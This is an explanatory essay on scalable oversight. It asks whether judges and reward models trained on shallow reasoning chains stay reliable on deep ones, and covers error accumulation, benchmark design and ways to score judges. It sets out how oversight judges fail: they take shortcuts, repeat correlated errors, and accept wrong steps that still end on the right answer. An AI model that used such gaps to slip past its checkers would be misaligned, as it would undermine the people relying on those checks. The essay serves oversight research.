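# Whether oversight learned on shallow problems extends to deeper compositional ones

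## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on supervising AI systems doing work that people cannot reliably check themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to supply reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that still works once models reach broadly human-level performance. One reason human checking fails is that a piece of reasoning can have too many steps. Most people can check a four-step derivation, but with forty steps they lose track or skim.

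A four-step calculation might start from 7, double it, subtract 3, double the result and add 5. Supervisors check several thousand worked calculations of this length and mark each one right or wrong. A developer trains a language model on their verdicts until its verdicts match theirs on new four-step calculations. The developer then gives the model a forty-step calculation that uses the same operations, longer than any the supervisors checked, and asks whether it is right. The question is whether anyone should believe the model's verdict.

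A problem's compositional depth is the number of dependent steps or nested operations between the problem and its answer. Depth usually grows with length, but the two are different. Forty unrelated one-line sums, for example, make a long problem with a depth of one.

### How judgments train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not careful. The next stage usually follows a recipe that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out for learning agents in general. People give feedback on samples of the system's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback to score new samples as a person would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first system, over many rounds of trial and error, towards whatever the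 reward model scores highly. The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires far more ratings than people have time to give. It therefore scores most of the behaviour that shapes the finished system without any person seeing that behaviour.

All this presupposes that the raters understand what they are rating. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike argued that the method will not scale because once a system does a very large amount of difficult work, people cannot look at all of it and will miss important bugs. In some fields, a machine can do the checking instead. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games as the sources of checks that are sound and take little effort to run today. It notes that human raters and learned models have to stand in elsewhere.

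The solver, which papers also call the generator or the policy, is the model that produces solutions. The judge is any model that assesses them, and a reward model is one kind of judge. Besides its role in training, a judge can be used to choose among finished solutions. For example, the solver might write sixteen attempts at a problem, and the judge's scores determine which one to keep.

One kind of judge, an outcome reward model, learns to predict whether the final answer is right. The version in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on easier mathematics and used on harder mathematics, makes this prediction at every token, and its prediction at the last token is the score. Another kind, a process reward model, learns to predict whether each step is right, where a step is typically a line of the solution. Its labels come from people who mark each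 line, or from an estimate made by having a solver continue from that line many times and taking the share of continuations that reach the right answer. In the forty-step case, a process reward model trained on four-step solutions has at least seen the kind of item it must judge, a single step with some work before it, while an outcome reward model must judge a whole solution longer than any it saw in training.

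Both of these return numbers, whereas a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) traces the idea to treating reward modelling as next-token prediction, which language models already do, and *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) identifies the explicit rationale as the difference from older reward models. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, which a person or another model can then check. A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer or verdict. Solvers and generative verifiers both write traces, so a generative verifier judging a deep problem may itself produce a long chain of reasoning in which it can make mistakes.

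### Correct labels on easy problems, or unreliable labels on hard ones

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides responses to the oversight problem into two kinds. Developers can train AI systems to help people evaluate, or they can supervise only the tasks that people judge well and rely on the model to generalize to the rest. The forty-step case is of the second kind. This is called easy-to-hard generalization, which means performance on harder problems after supervision on easier ones only.

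Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it with a ratio they call the supervision gap recovered. It takes three accuracies on the same hard test questions, from a model that learned from easy data, one that learned from hard data and one with no task-specific examples at all:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

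If the untrained model scores 40%, the hard-trained one 60% and the easy-trained one 55%, the ratio is 75%. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100% across four question-answering datasets. In one comparison, the easy data were arithmetic word problems with two or three steps, and the test problems had six to eleven. These results are encouraging, but the ratio can be high even when accuracy on hard problems is poor, and accuracy did fall as problems got harder. The models were also solvers rather than judges. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) reports an earlier, more modest result for judges. A reward model tuned on easy Raven matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern, reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

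Weak-to-strong generalization is a neighbouring problem that is easy to confuse with this one. Here the labels do cover the hard problems, but the supervisor who supplies them is unreliable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2023) simulated this using only models. A small model trained on correct labels went on to label fresh examples, and a much larger model was trained on those imperfect labels, then compared with the same large model trained on correct ones. The large model nearly always outperformed its supervisor. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor of about GPT-2's ability recovered roughly half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached with correct labels. The worst result was on reward modelling, a judging task in which the large model had to predict which of two chatbot replies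 people prefer, where it recovered only about 10% of the gap. These are old models, and Leike cautions that a small model is only an analogy for a human supervisor.

In the running example, weak-to-strong training would mean that the supervisors marked the forty-step calculations and made many mistakes, which the model could learn. Easy-to-hard training has no wrong labels to copy, but many different rules fit the four-step calculations equally well, and the labels give no basis for choosing which one to apply to the forty-step calculations.

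Clean labels do not remove that trouble, as a chess experiment by Burns and colleagues illustrates. They trained models to find the first move of puzzles that human players find easy, with cutoffs between 800 and 1300 on the Elo rating scale, and tested them on puzzles above 2000. Every training label was correct. The models improved somewhat beyond the range they had trained on, often up to about 1500, yet on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. (These too were solvers, and the scale is one of graded difficulty, which says little about the number of steps.)

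### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the hope for judges rests on the claim that, for many tasks worth solving, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues made this an explicit assumption of their programme, but noted that checking a bare answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as finding it. They argue that requiring the solver to explain the answer restores the advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write.

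How easy a claim is to check depends on both the problem and the working shown. For example, confirming that a very large number is the product of exactly two primes generally requires factoring it, which can be hopelessly slow. If the two primes are also given, a computer can confirm it in a moment. A derivation with all its steps written out is therefore a favourable case for checking.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three gaps between generating and verifying that the literature tends to conflate. The computational gap comes from the distinction in complexity theory between problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it, and the aesthetic gap is the difference between writing great prose and recognizing it. They trained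 eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could consistently verify a fact before they could produce it. This finding does not carry over to derivations, because they deliberately used facts that need no chain of reasoning. Their observation that the difficulty of verification depends on the wrong answers does carry over. "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London", and similarly a judge that catches careless errors may still miss plausible ones.

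The claim that judging a solution is easier than producing one compares the two tasks on the same problem, so it doesn't establish whether a judge trained on shallow problems can handle deep ones. Sun and colleagues hypothesized that because judging is easier, skill at it will also generalize further beyond the training range than skill at solving. This hypothesis needs separate testing because it could be false even if judging is always easier than solving.

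### Two expectations about depth

One optimistic expectation is that oversight learned on shallow problems will extend to deeper ones. A derivation is correct if every step follows from what came before. Checking line 37 is the same sort of task as checking line 3, so a judge that can check any single step can check any number of them, one at a time.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give this a precise form. Their verifier receives the problem and the first few steps, and answers yes if the last of these steps is a legitimate inference from the rest. It runs on the first step, then on the first two, and so on to the end. If every run returns yes, the derivation passes. Otherwise the first no marks the first faulty step, and what the verifier would make of later steps does not matter. They prove that the number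 of labelled derivations sufficient to learn such a verifier is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\text{VCdim}(H)\,\log T + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where *T* is the greatest length of a derivation, ε is the tolerated share of derivations on which the verifier slips anywhere up to the first fault, δ is the tolerated chance that the learning fails, and VCdim(*H*) measures how rich the set of candidate verifiers is. Length enters only through its logarithm. Going from four steps to forty multiplies that term by less than three.

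However, the guarantee requires training and test derivations to come from the same distribution, with the same maximum length, and the forty-step case violates this condition. Under the theorem, a verifier can learn to check forty-step derivations from few examples if someone can label examples of that length. The theorem does not cover a verifier trained only on four-step derivations, and Balcan and colleagues leave arbitrarily long derivations as an open question.

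The first reason to expect oversight to do worse on deeper problems is that errors accumulate. A judge of this kind passes a correct derivation only if it accepts every step. If it wrongly rejects one correct step in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 4% of correct four-step derivations and about a third of correct forty-step ones, even though its accuracy on single steps is the same in both cases.

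The judge may well become worse on longer problems, too. Checking line 37 logically requires only a few of the earlier lines, but the judge has to find them among 36, and no training example required such a long search. Or the judge may never have learned to check steps. Four-step calculations that start from small numbers mostly end in small numbers, so a judge could do fairly well by rejecting large answers. That rule is useless at forty steps, because correct answers are also large after many doublings. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) discusses the same possible causes for models that judge logical statements true or false: errors that cascade through a long reasoning trace, difficulty with long contexts, and shortcut solutions that generalize poorly.

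In recent experiments, solvers sometimes carry a skill to greater depth and sometimes do not. *SanSi* (2026) used program-generated puzzles that need an exact number of dependent steps. On one family of puzzles, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 74.3% at the depths it had trained on and 50.0% at other depths, where chance is 50%. Longer training raised the first figure to 80.5% but left the second near chance, while a model that passes its input repeatedly through the same layers scored 72.6% at the unseen depths. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), training at depths 2 and 4 brought a gain of 20 percentage points at depth 6 but only 7 at depth 8, and adding depth-8 problems to the training data largely closed the shortfall at depth 8. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), by contrast, a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions that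 link two facts scored 90.7% on questions that link three and 88.0% on questions that link five. Given these mixed results, it would be rash to infer from solvers how judges behave.

### Why vary depth

A question can be hard for many reasons. Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating, question length and number of reasoning steps, and found that the measures often disagree about which questions are hard. A college physics question may be harder than a school one because it takes more steps or because it requires a fact the judge never learned, and when a judge fails on it, the failure doesn't reveal which was the cause.

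Varying depth, the number of operations chained together in a problem, allows a cleaner test. A program can chain forty doublings and subtractions as easily as four. The operations stay the same, so if a judge handles them at depth four but fails at depth forty, missing knowledge can't explain the failure. The program also computes the correct answer, so researchers can score verdicts on problems far too deep for any supervisor to check, which they want to study but normally can't measure.

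The control is imperfect. Besides depth, Tong and colleagues track breadth, the number of different problems that exist at a given size. A family of problems can be deep and narrow or shallow and broad, and a judge that has seen most of a narrow family may appear to reason when it has mainly memorized. Deeper problems also tend to have longer text, so a drop in accuracy between four steps and forty could come from the added dependence between steps or just from the added length.

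## How depth is varied and how a judge is scored

To vary depth and nothing else, an experimenter needs problems whose single steps stay equally easy however many of them there are. Arithmetic on last digits works well. Each problem gives a starting digit and a list of steps of the form

$$x_{i+1} = (a\,x_i + b) \bmod 10$$

where *a* and *b* are small whole numbers that can differ from step to step, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. If the current digit is 4 and the step is "multiply by 3 and add 1", the result is 13, so the next digit is 3. Answers stay between 0 and 9 at any depth, which removes the clue that large answers gave in the doubling example. With multipliers from 1 to 9 and added numbers from 0 to 9, only 900 different single steps exist. Training on chains of up to four steps can cover all of them, which leaves no unfamiliar arithmetic for the tests at 8, 16 and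 32 steps.

### Ways of counting depth

The common ways of counting depth all give the same number for a plain chain like this, but they differ for other problems. Tong and colleagues count the steps of a proof in PITA, their dataset of logical statements. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) counts levels of nesting among functions that transform strings. The expression f7(f11(x), f3(x)) uses three functions but has a depth of two, because f11 and f3 do not depend on each other.

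*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a generator of school-style arithmetic problems, counts the operations on the shortest route to the answer. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws the calculation as a graph, with an arrow from each value to every value computed from it, and measures the longest path from an input to the answer. The two counts differ when operations can run in parallel. Adding eight numbers always takes seven additions. A running total makes a path of seven, but adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs until one remains, makes a path of three. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to hit a target, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that how well solvers generalize depends on the structure of the combination as well as its length.

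The length of the longest path depends on the method of solving as well as on the problem. Someone working through a 32-step chain in order needs all 32 steps, but a system that can do many operations at once can merge neighbouring steps. For example, "multiply by 3 and add 1" followed by "multiply by 7 and add 5" has the same effect on the last digit as adding 2. Each round of merging halves the chain, so five rounds reduce it from 32 steps to 1.

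The judge's task also depends on whether it sees the intermediate digits or only a proposed final digit. If it sees only the final digit, it has to work out the whole chain or find a shortcut. The problem is 32 steps deep in both cases, but a result for one task may not hold for the other.

### What else changes when depth does

The extra text that comes with depth can lower accuracy by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens of blank space between the facts of a problem and its question. At the greatest length, GPT-4o's score fell 7 points on grade-school mathematics and Claude 3.5's fell almost 68 on multiple-choice knowledge questions, while Gemini's rose 6 on the mathematics. Blank space adds no reasoning, so depth did not cause these drops. However, these models are old, and they were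 tested as solvers rather than judges.

Irrelevant facts cause a different difficulty, because the model has to find the lines that matter. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, vary this separately from depth. Their stories follow objects that change hands, and depth is the number of events affecting the object in question. A second setting adds clutter in the form of parallel chains of events, more people and more exchanges between the chains. Ten depths and six levels of clutter give 60 combinations. The team pre-trained a small solver on depths 1 to 4 with little clutter, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Further training that covered both depth and clutter brought broader gains than training that covered only one.

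Even a well-controlled generator can leak the answer. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives the example of a chain of family relations in which every link is "parent of", which a model can solve by counting relation words without following the chain. The experiment therefore shuffled the sentences, added irrelevant ones and gave every chain exactly one change of direction, so that deeper chains had more generations to sum but the same shape.

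Many generators have a size setting, which may or may not track depth. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) built 400 generators for training solvers, each with a program that writes problems and another that checks answers. The difficulty level sets, for example, the length of the list in a sorting task and the size of the expression in an integration task. Zeng and colleagues designed the levels so that solving an easier problem is always part of, or reducible to, solving a harder one. During training, the level rises once the solver gets 90% of problems right at the current top level. The levels give a sensible ordering within each generator, but level 5 in sorting has no fixed relation to level 5 in integration, and neither counts dependent steps.

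The number of moves a puzzle needs can grow quickly or slowly with its size, and more moves don't always make it harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves and a puzzle with 2*n* checkers needs (*n* + 1)² − 1, so at *n* = 10 they need 1,023 and 120 moves respectively. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on getting pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a smaller boat, where few legal routes exist.

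Human grades of difficulty are a poor substitute for a count of steps. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard questions are for such models. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Sorting competition problems by grade, or even by number of steps, therefore does not necessarily sort them by what makes them hard for a model.

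### Right chains and corrupted ones

To make a wrong chain, a program copies the correct one up to a chosen step, writes a wrong digit there, and continues correctly from the wrong digit:

| Step | Operation | Right chain | Chain with an error at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Multiply by 3, add 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Multiply by 7, add 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Multiply by 9, add 4 | 8 | 4 |
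| 4 | Multiply by 3, add 3 | 7 | 5 |

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, make pairs of logical derivations this way. A symbolic prover recomputes the steps after the error. For most kinds of error, it also tests whether the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier lines. If it does, the step isn't wrong, and they discard the example. Recomputing the later steps keeps the number of faults at one. If the program changed only the 3 to a 5, step 2 would also be wrong, since 7 × 5 + 5 ends in 0, not 6.

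Step 1 of the corrupted chain is clearly wrong, but the later steps are harder to label because each follows from the line before, yet its digit differs from the true one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions with errors marked by experts, avoids this ambiguity by labelling only the earliest wrong step.

Labels based on the final answer can contradict labels based on steps. Suppose step 2 were "multiply by 5 and add 1". The right chain would still go from 3 to 6, because 5 × 3 + 1 = 16 and only the last digit is kept. The corrupted chain would also reach 6, because 5 × 5 + 1 = 26. It would then read 4, 5, 6, 8, 7 and end on the right answer, so an outcome reward model would be trained to accept it, while a process reward model would be trained to reject its first step.

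Longer chains are more likely to end on the right answer despite a wrong step. Multiplying by 5 erases any even difference between two digits, and multiplying by an even number erases a difference of 5. If the program picks multipliers from 1 to 9 with equal probability and places one random wrong digit at a random step, about 16% of corrupted four-step chains end on the right answer, compared with about 74% of corrupted 32-step chains.

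It also gives the judge a shortcut. Once a stretch of the chain contains both a multiplication by 5 and one by an even number, nothing before that stretch affects the answer. In 69% of long chains, the last ten steps contain both. A judge that read only those ten steps could predict outcomes well at depth 32 while missing most of the wrong steps, and a researcher who looked only at outcomes would wrongly conclude that it can judge 32-step reasoning. Using only the multipliers 1, 3, 7 and 9 removes the shortcut. They always send different digits to different digits, so a single error changes the final answer at any depth.

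The same disagreement arises in ordinary mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of the sampled GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. This compares problems by difficulty rather than depth. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied depth in a controlled way, from 5 to 50 steps, and found that 14.5% of solvers' correct answers came with incorrect intermediate reasoning.

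A judge can also recognize corrupted chains by their style. In *EST-PRM* (2026), people checked 200 corrupted solutions for this and found that 98% kept the tone and formatting of the original. The arithmetic example has no prose, but it does have numerical clues. "Multiply by 4 and add 2" always gives an even digit, so a judge can reject an odd one without doing the multiplication. Restricting the multipliers to 1, 3, 7 and 9 also removes that clue.

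### The base-rate trap

Instead of corrupting chains, a researcher could collect them from a solver. Suppose the solver gets each step right 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them. The share of its chains with every step right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, at four steps and 0.95³², or about 19%, at 32 steps. A judge that accepts every chain will therefore seem to get worse with depth, falling from 81% to 19% accuracy, although its behavior hasn't changed. A judge that rejects every chain will seem to improve from 19% to 81%.

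Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula for solvers and state that it is a simplification. When they had models keep a running total, accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering were largely free of this effect. If step accuracy falls with depth, correct long chains are even rarer than the formula predicts, which makes the trap worse.

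The remedy is to score right and wrong chains separately. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong chains that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right chains that it fails. (Both can also be computed for single steps.) Balanced accuracy combines them:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false acceptance rate} + \text{false rejection rate}}{2}$$

It is 50% for a judge that accepts everything, for one that rejects everything and for one that flips a coin, whatever the mix of chains. Now take a more useful judge, with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% at every depth. Its balanced accuracy is always 85%, but other figures change:

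| Depth | Chains fully right | Judge's plain accuracy | Accepted chains that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | 66% | 87% | 90% |
| 16 | 44% | 84% | 78% |
| 32 | 19% | 82% | 52% |

The last column shows that at depth 32, nearly half of the chains the judge accepts are wrong, even though it judges as well as it did at depth 4. So balanced accuracy is the right measure of whether a judge's skill extends to deeper problems, but it doesn't measure how far a developer can trust an accepted answer, because that also depends on the solver.

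The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3% of which are violations. The first judge has lower plain accuracy than the second (85% against 90%) but higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), because it catches many more of the rare violations. The paper also shows that a judge's errors shrink the measured difference between solvers. If two solvers differ by 10 points in their share of right solutions, a judge with error rates of 20% on one class of solution and 10% on the other will, on average, report a difference of 7 points. A judge whose error rates rise with depth would therefore make good and bad solvers look increasingly alike on deep problems.

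In first-error detection, the judge names the earliest wrong step in a chain or says that there is none, which is more informative than accepting or rejecting the whole chain. Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy separately on chains with and without an error, then take the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. A judge that is right on 90% of correct chains and finds the first error in 60% of wrong ones scores 72%, and one that accepts everything scores zero. They call this F1, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses the same definition. This differs from the more common F1 score, which is computed from precision and recall. Collot and colleagues criticize that score because it shifts with the mix of right and wrong items.

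First-error detection is more demanding than labelling steps. On 100 derivations of seven to ten steps, Chi and Wang found that GPT-5, acting as a judge, labelled 86.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 57.5% of the time. First-error detection also gets harder with depth simply because there are more steps to choose from. Someone who knows that a chain has one error and guesses its position will be right 25% of the time at four steps and about 3% of the time at 32.

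### A sound test

For the last-digit chains, a sound test would have equal numbers of right and wrong chains at each of the depths 8, 16 and 32. Each wrong chain would contain one error, and the errors would be spread evenly over the possible positions. Chains collected from the 95% solver would make a worse test, even after balancing, because the wrong ones contain 1.1 errors on average at four steps and 2.0 at 32, which gives the judge more chances to notice an error in the deep chains. The same program or solver must also write the chains at every depth. If a stronger solver wrote the deep ones, its mistakes might be subtler, and a drop in the judge's score could come from solver strength rather than depth.

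A length-matched control separates the effect of depth from the effect of having many lines to check. It can consist of eight unrelated four-step chains in a single document, with at most one error among them. The judge has 32 lines to check, as it does in a single 32-step chain, but no line depends on more than three earlier ones. If the judge does equally badly on both, it struggles with long documents or many checks. If it does well on the short chains and badly on the single chain, depth is the more likely cause. Blank padding would be a weaker control because it matches the length of the text but not the number of checks.

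The test also needs a ceiling judge, which starts from the same model and gets the same number of labelled examples, but with the program's correct labels on 32-step chains. Suppose the ceiling judge reaches a balanced accuracy of 92% at depth 32 and the judge trained on short chains reaches 70%. The 22-point gap is then due to shallow training. If the ceiling judge also reaches only 70%, the problem is that the task is too hard for this model and this amount of training, not that the labels were shallow. The ceiling judge must also get every other advantage the tested judge gets. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward models an extra round of fine-tuning, they gave it to the ceiling models too.

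One further comparison is useful if supervisors make mistakes even on short chains. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies reward models that predict people's preferences, splits the shortfall from the ceiling into two parts. With depth in place of its change of subject area, the split would be

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{deep, correct}} - A_{\text{shallow, correct}}}_{\text{cost of training at the wrong depth}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{shallow, correct}} - A_{\text{shallow, supervisors}}}_{\text{cost of the supervisors' mistakes}}$$

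where each *A* is a judge's accuracy on deep chains, and the subscript gives the depth and source of its training labels. Only the first part concerns easy-to-hard generalization.

### Sixteen solvers on chains of up to 128 steps

A benchmark from November 2026 shows both why controlling depth is appealing and how easily a test can go wrong. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen language models as solvers. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Seven were instruction-tuned models that answered directly, and nine were reasoning models, which can write a long trace before answering.

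In the plain version, each problem is a chain of implications between meaningless names: if A then B, if B then C, and so on. The problem states that the first item holds and asks whether the last is true, with "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" as the options. Chain length doubled from 1 to 128, with 20 problems at each length. The models had little trouble. At 128 steps, fourteen of the sixteen scored at least 95%, including all seven instruction-tuned models at 100%. The exceptions were two DeepSeek-R1 models, at 85% and 70%. (Islam and colleagues left out answers cut short by length limits, so one of the perfect scores rests on only three problems.)

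The next phase fixed the chain at four steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most models held steady up to 32. At 128, three had fallen to 80%, and the larger of the two weak DeepSeek models had already dropped to 65% at 64 rules, where its run ended. (For most models, testing stopped once accuracy fell below 95%.)

The models failed in the last phase, which used a five-step chain, some irrelevant rules and a statement contradicting something the chain implies midway. Only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave that answer, and the other, Mistral Small 3.2, gave it once in 320 attempts. The reasoning models' accuracy ranged from 7.5% to 72.5%. Taken at face value, these results mean that a contradiction in a five-step problem is far harder for these models than 128 steps of clean deduction.

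The scores don't establish that, because the correct answer was "True" in every problem of the first two phases. A program that always printed "True" would score 100%, 100% and 0%, the same as Gemma 3 27B. The prompt also didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when statements conflict, so some models may have detected the contradiction but interpreted the task differently. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for balanced answers. A simple start would be to remove one link from half of the long chains, making "Indeterminate" the correct answer for those. A model that always answered "True" would then score 50% at every length.

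## How a judge's errors on single steps add up with depth

For a judge that passes a solution only if every step passes, simple formulas show how quickly errors accumulate with depth. Let *a* now stand for the judge's false acceptance rate on single steps and *r* for its false rejection rate. Suppose for the moment that both rates are the same at every depth and that mistakes on different steps are independent. A chain of *n* right steps then passes with probability

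$$(1-r)^n$$

If a judge rejects 2% of correct steps (*r* = 2%), a correct chain passes 92% of the time at 4 steps and 52% of the time at 32. 2% is a low rate, given that GPT-5 mislabelled 13.4% of steps in Chi and Wang's test. To pass 90% of correct 32-step chains, a judge could reject only about one correct step in 300.

A chain with exactly one wrong step passes if the judge accepts that step and also accepts all the right ones, which has probability

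$$a(1-r)^{n-1}$$

This falls with depth, so the judge seems to get better at catching wrong chains. In fact it is just more likely to reject a right step somewhere along the way. With *a* at 20% and *r* at 2%, the figures are:

| Depth | Right chains that pass | One-error chains that pass | Balanced accuracy | First error correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 19% | 87% | 78% |
| 8 | 85% | 17% | 84% | 75% |
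| 16 | 72% | 15% | 79% | 69% |
| 32 | 52% | 11% | 71% | 60% |

The last column covers chains with one error, with the errors spread evenly across step positions. To locate the error, the judge must accept every step before it and then reject the incorrect step.

We should therefore expect balanced accuracy to drop from 87% to 71% even if the judge's skill at checking steps carries over perfectly to deeper problems. An experimenter who reports only verdicts on whole chains can't tell this judge from one that checks steps less well at depth 32. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to measure error rates on single steps separately at each depth.

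A developer could have the judge reject a step only when it is more confident, which lowers *r* but raises *a*. If *r* fell to 0.3% and *a* rose to 50%, the judge would pass 91% of correct 32-step chains, but also 46% of those with one error. Its balanced accuracy would be 73%, hardly better than before.

### When mistakes are not independent

A judge's mistakes often cluster in certain chains. Suppose the judge rejects 20% of the correct steps in one chain out of ten, perhaps because the notation is unfamiliar, and none in the others. The average *r* is still 2%, but correct chains pass 94% of the time at 4 steps and 90% of the time at 32. If the rate varies from chain to chain, more correct chains pass than the formula predicts from the average rate.

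A judge can also repeat its mistakes, which limits how much voting helps. If the judge's mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts on each step cuts *r* from 2% to 0.12%, and correct 32-step chains pass 96% of the time instead of about half. But if the judge always rejects the same 18 of the 900 possible steps in last-digit arithmetic, the three verdicts are always identical. In that case *r* stays at 2%, and correct 32-step chains still pass only about half the time. Repeated false acceptances are more dangerous. With *a* at 20%, the judge accepts both of two wrong steps in a chain 4% of the time if its mistakes are independent. If the solver makes the same kind of error twice and the judge either notices that kind or doesn't, the judge accepts both 20% of the time.

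Even tiny errors can matter if they all favour the same choice and the judge is guiding a solver. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this for an artificial language with three letters, one of them forbidden. The solver writes one letter at a time, guided by a judge that estimates the chance of finishing without the forbidden letter. The judge overrates any string ending in one of the two permitted letters by a small factor, 1 + ε, so each choice slightly favours that letter. Over *H* letters, this bias shifts the letter's average count by an amount of order ε*H*, while chance varies the count by only about √*H*. The gap between the actual and intended distributions of outputs therefore grows at least as fast as ε√*H*, until the two barely overlap.

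Every output in this example is correct, since none contains the forbidden letter, but the judge's errors distort the mix of outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that this drift is avoidable. Their algorithm sometimes erases the latest letter, with a probability that depends on the judge's scores, and for a broad class of judging errors its output doesn't degrade with length.

### Product or minimum

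Process reward models usually return a score between 0 and 1 for each step, and a developer has to combine these into a score for the whole solution. Multiplying them is correct if each score is an accurate probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps are right. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, interpret step scores this way and note that this interpretation fits the usual training data, in which solutions stop at the first wrong step. The main alternative is to use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

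Scoring a solution by the product of its step scores penalizes length. Thirty-two sound steps scored 0.98 each have a product of 0.52, while a four-step solution with three such steps and one doubtful step, scored 0.6, has a product of 0.56. The doubtful solution therefore ranks higher. Using the minimum step score reverses the ranking, 0.98 to 0.6, but errors still accumulate with depth, because a solution whose minimum must exceed 0.5 passes only if every step does. If 2% of right steps score below 0.5 by accident, and these errors are independent, then 1 − 0.98³², or 48%, of right 32-step solutions will contain at least one such step and fail.

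Fadeeva and colleagues compared the minimum and product rules across five ways of using a judge. Average accuracy on five benchmarks differed by less than 2 percentage points, and neither rule was consistently better. The largest gap was on 100 logic puzzles, where the minimum beat the product by 65.3% to 56.2% when the scores were used to weight a vote among 25 solutions. With their own method, the product won on the same puzzles by 64.5% to 61.0%. However, this comparison provides little evidence about depth, because solutions averaged only 3 to 10.5 steps depending on the benchmark, and the judge compared only solutions to the same problem, which tend to be similar in length.

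### A solver that retries rejected steps

In the cases so far, a single false rejection has caused the whole solution to be rejected. A false rejection does less harm if the solver can try the step again. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analyse this arrangement in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. The solver proposes a step, and the judge accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the solver proposes again from the same position until the judge accepts a step.

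Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- The step is right and the judge accepts it, with probability μ(1 − *r*).
- The step is wrong and the judge accepts it, with probability (1 − μ)*a*.
- The judge rejects the step, and the solver tries again.

Since rejections only lead to further attempts, the chance that the step finally accepted is right is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

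$$\frac{\mu(1-r)}{\mu(1-r)+(1-\mu)a}$$

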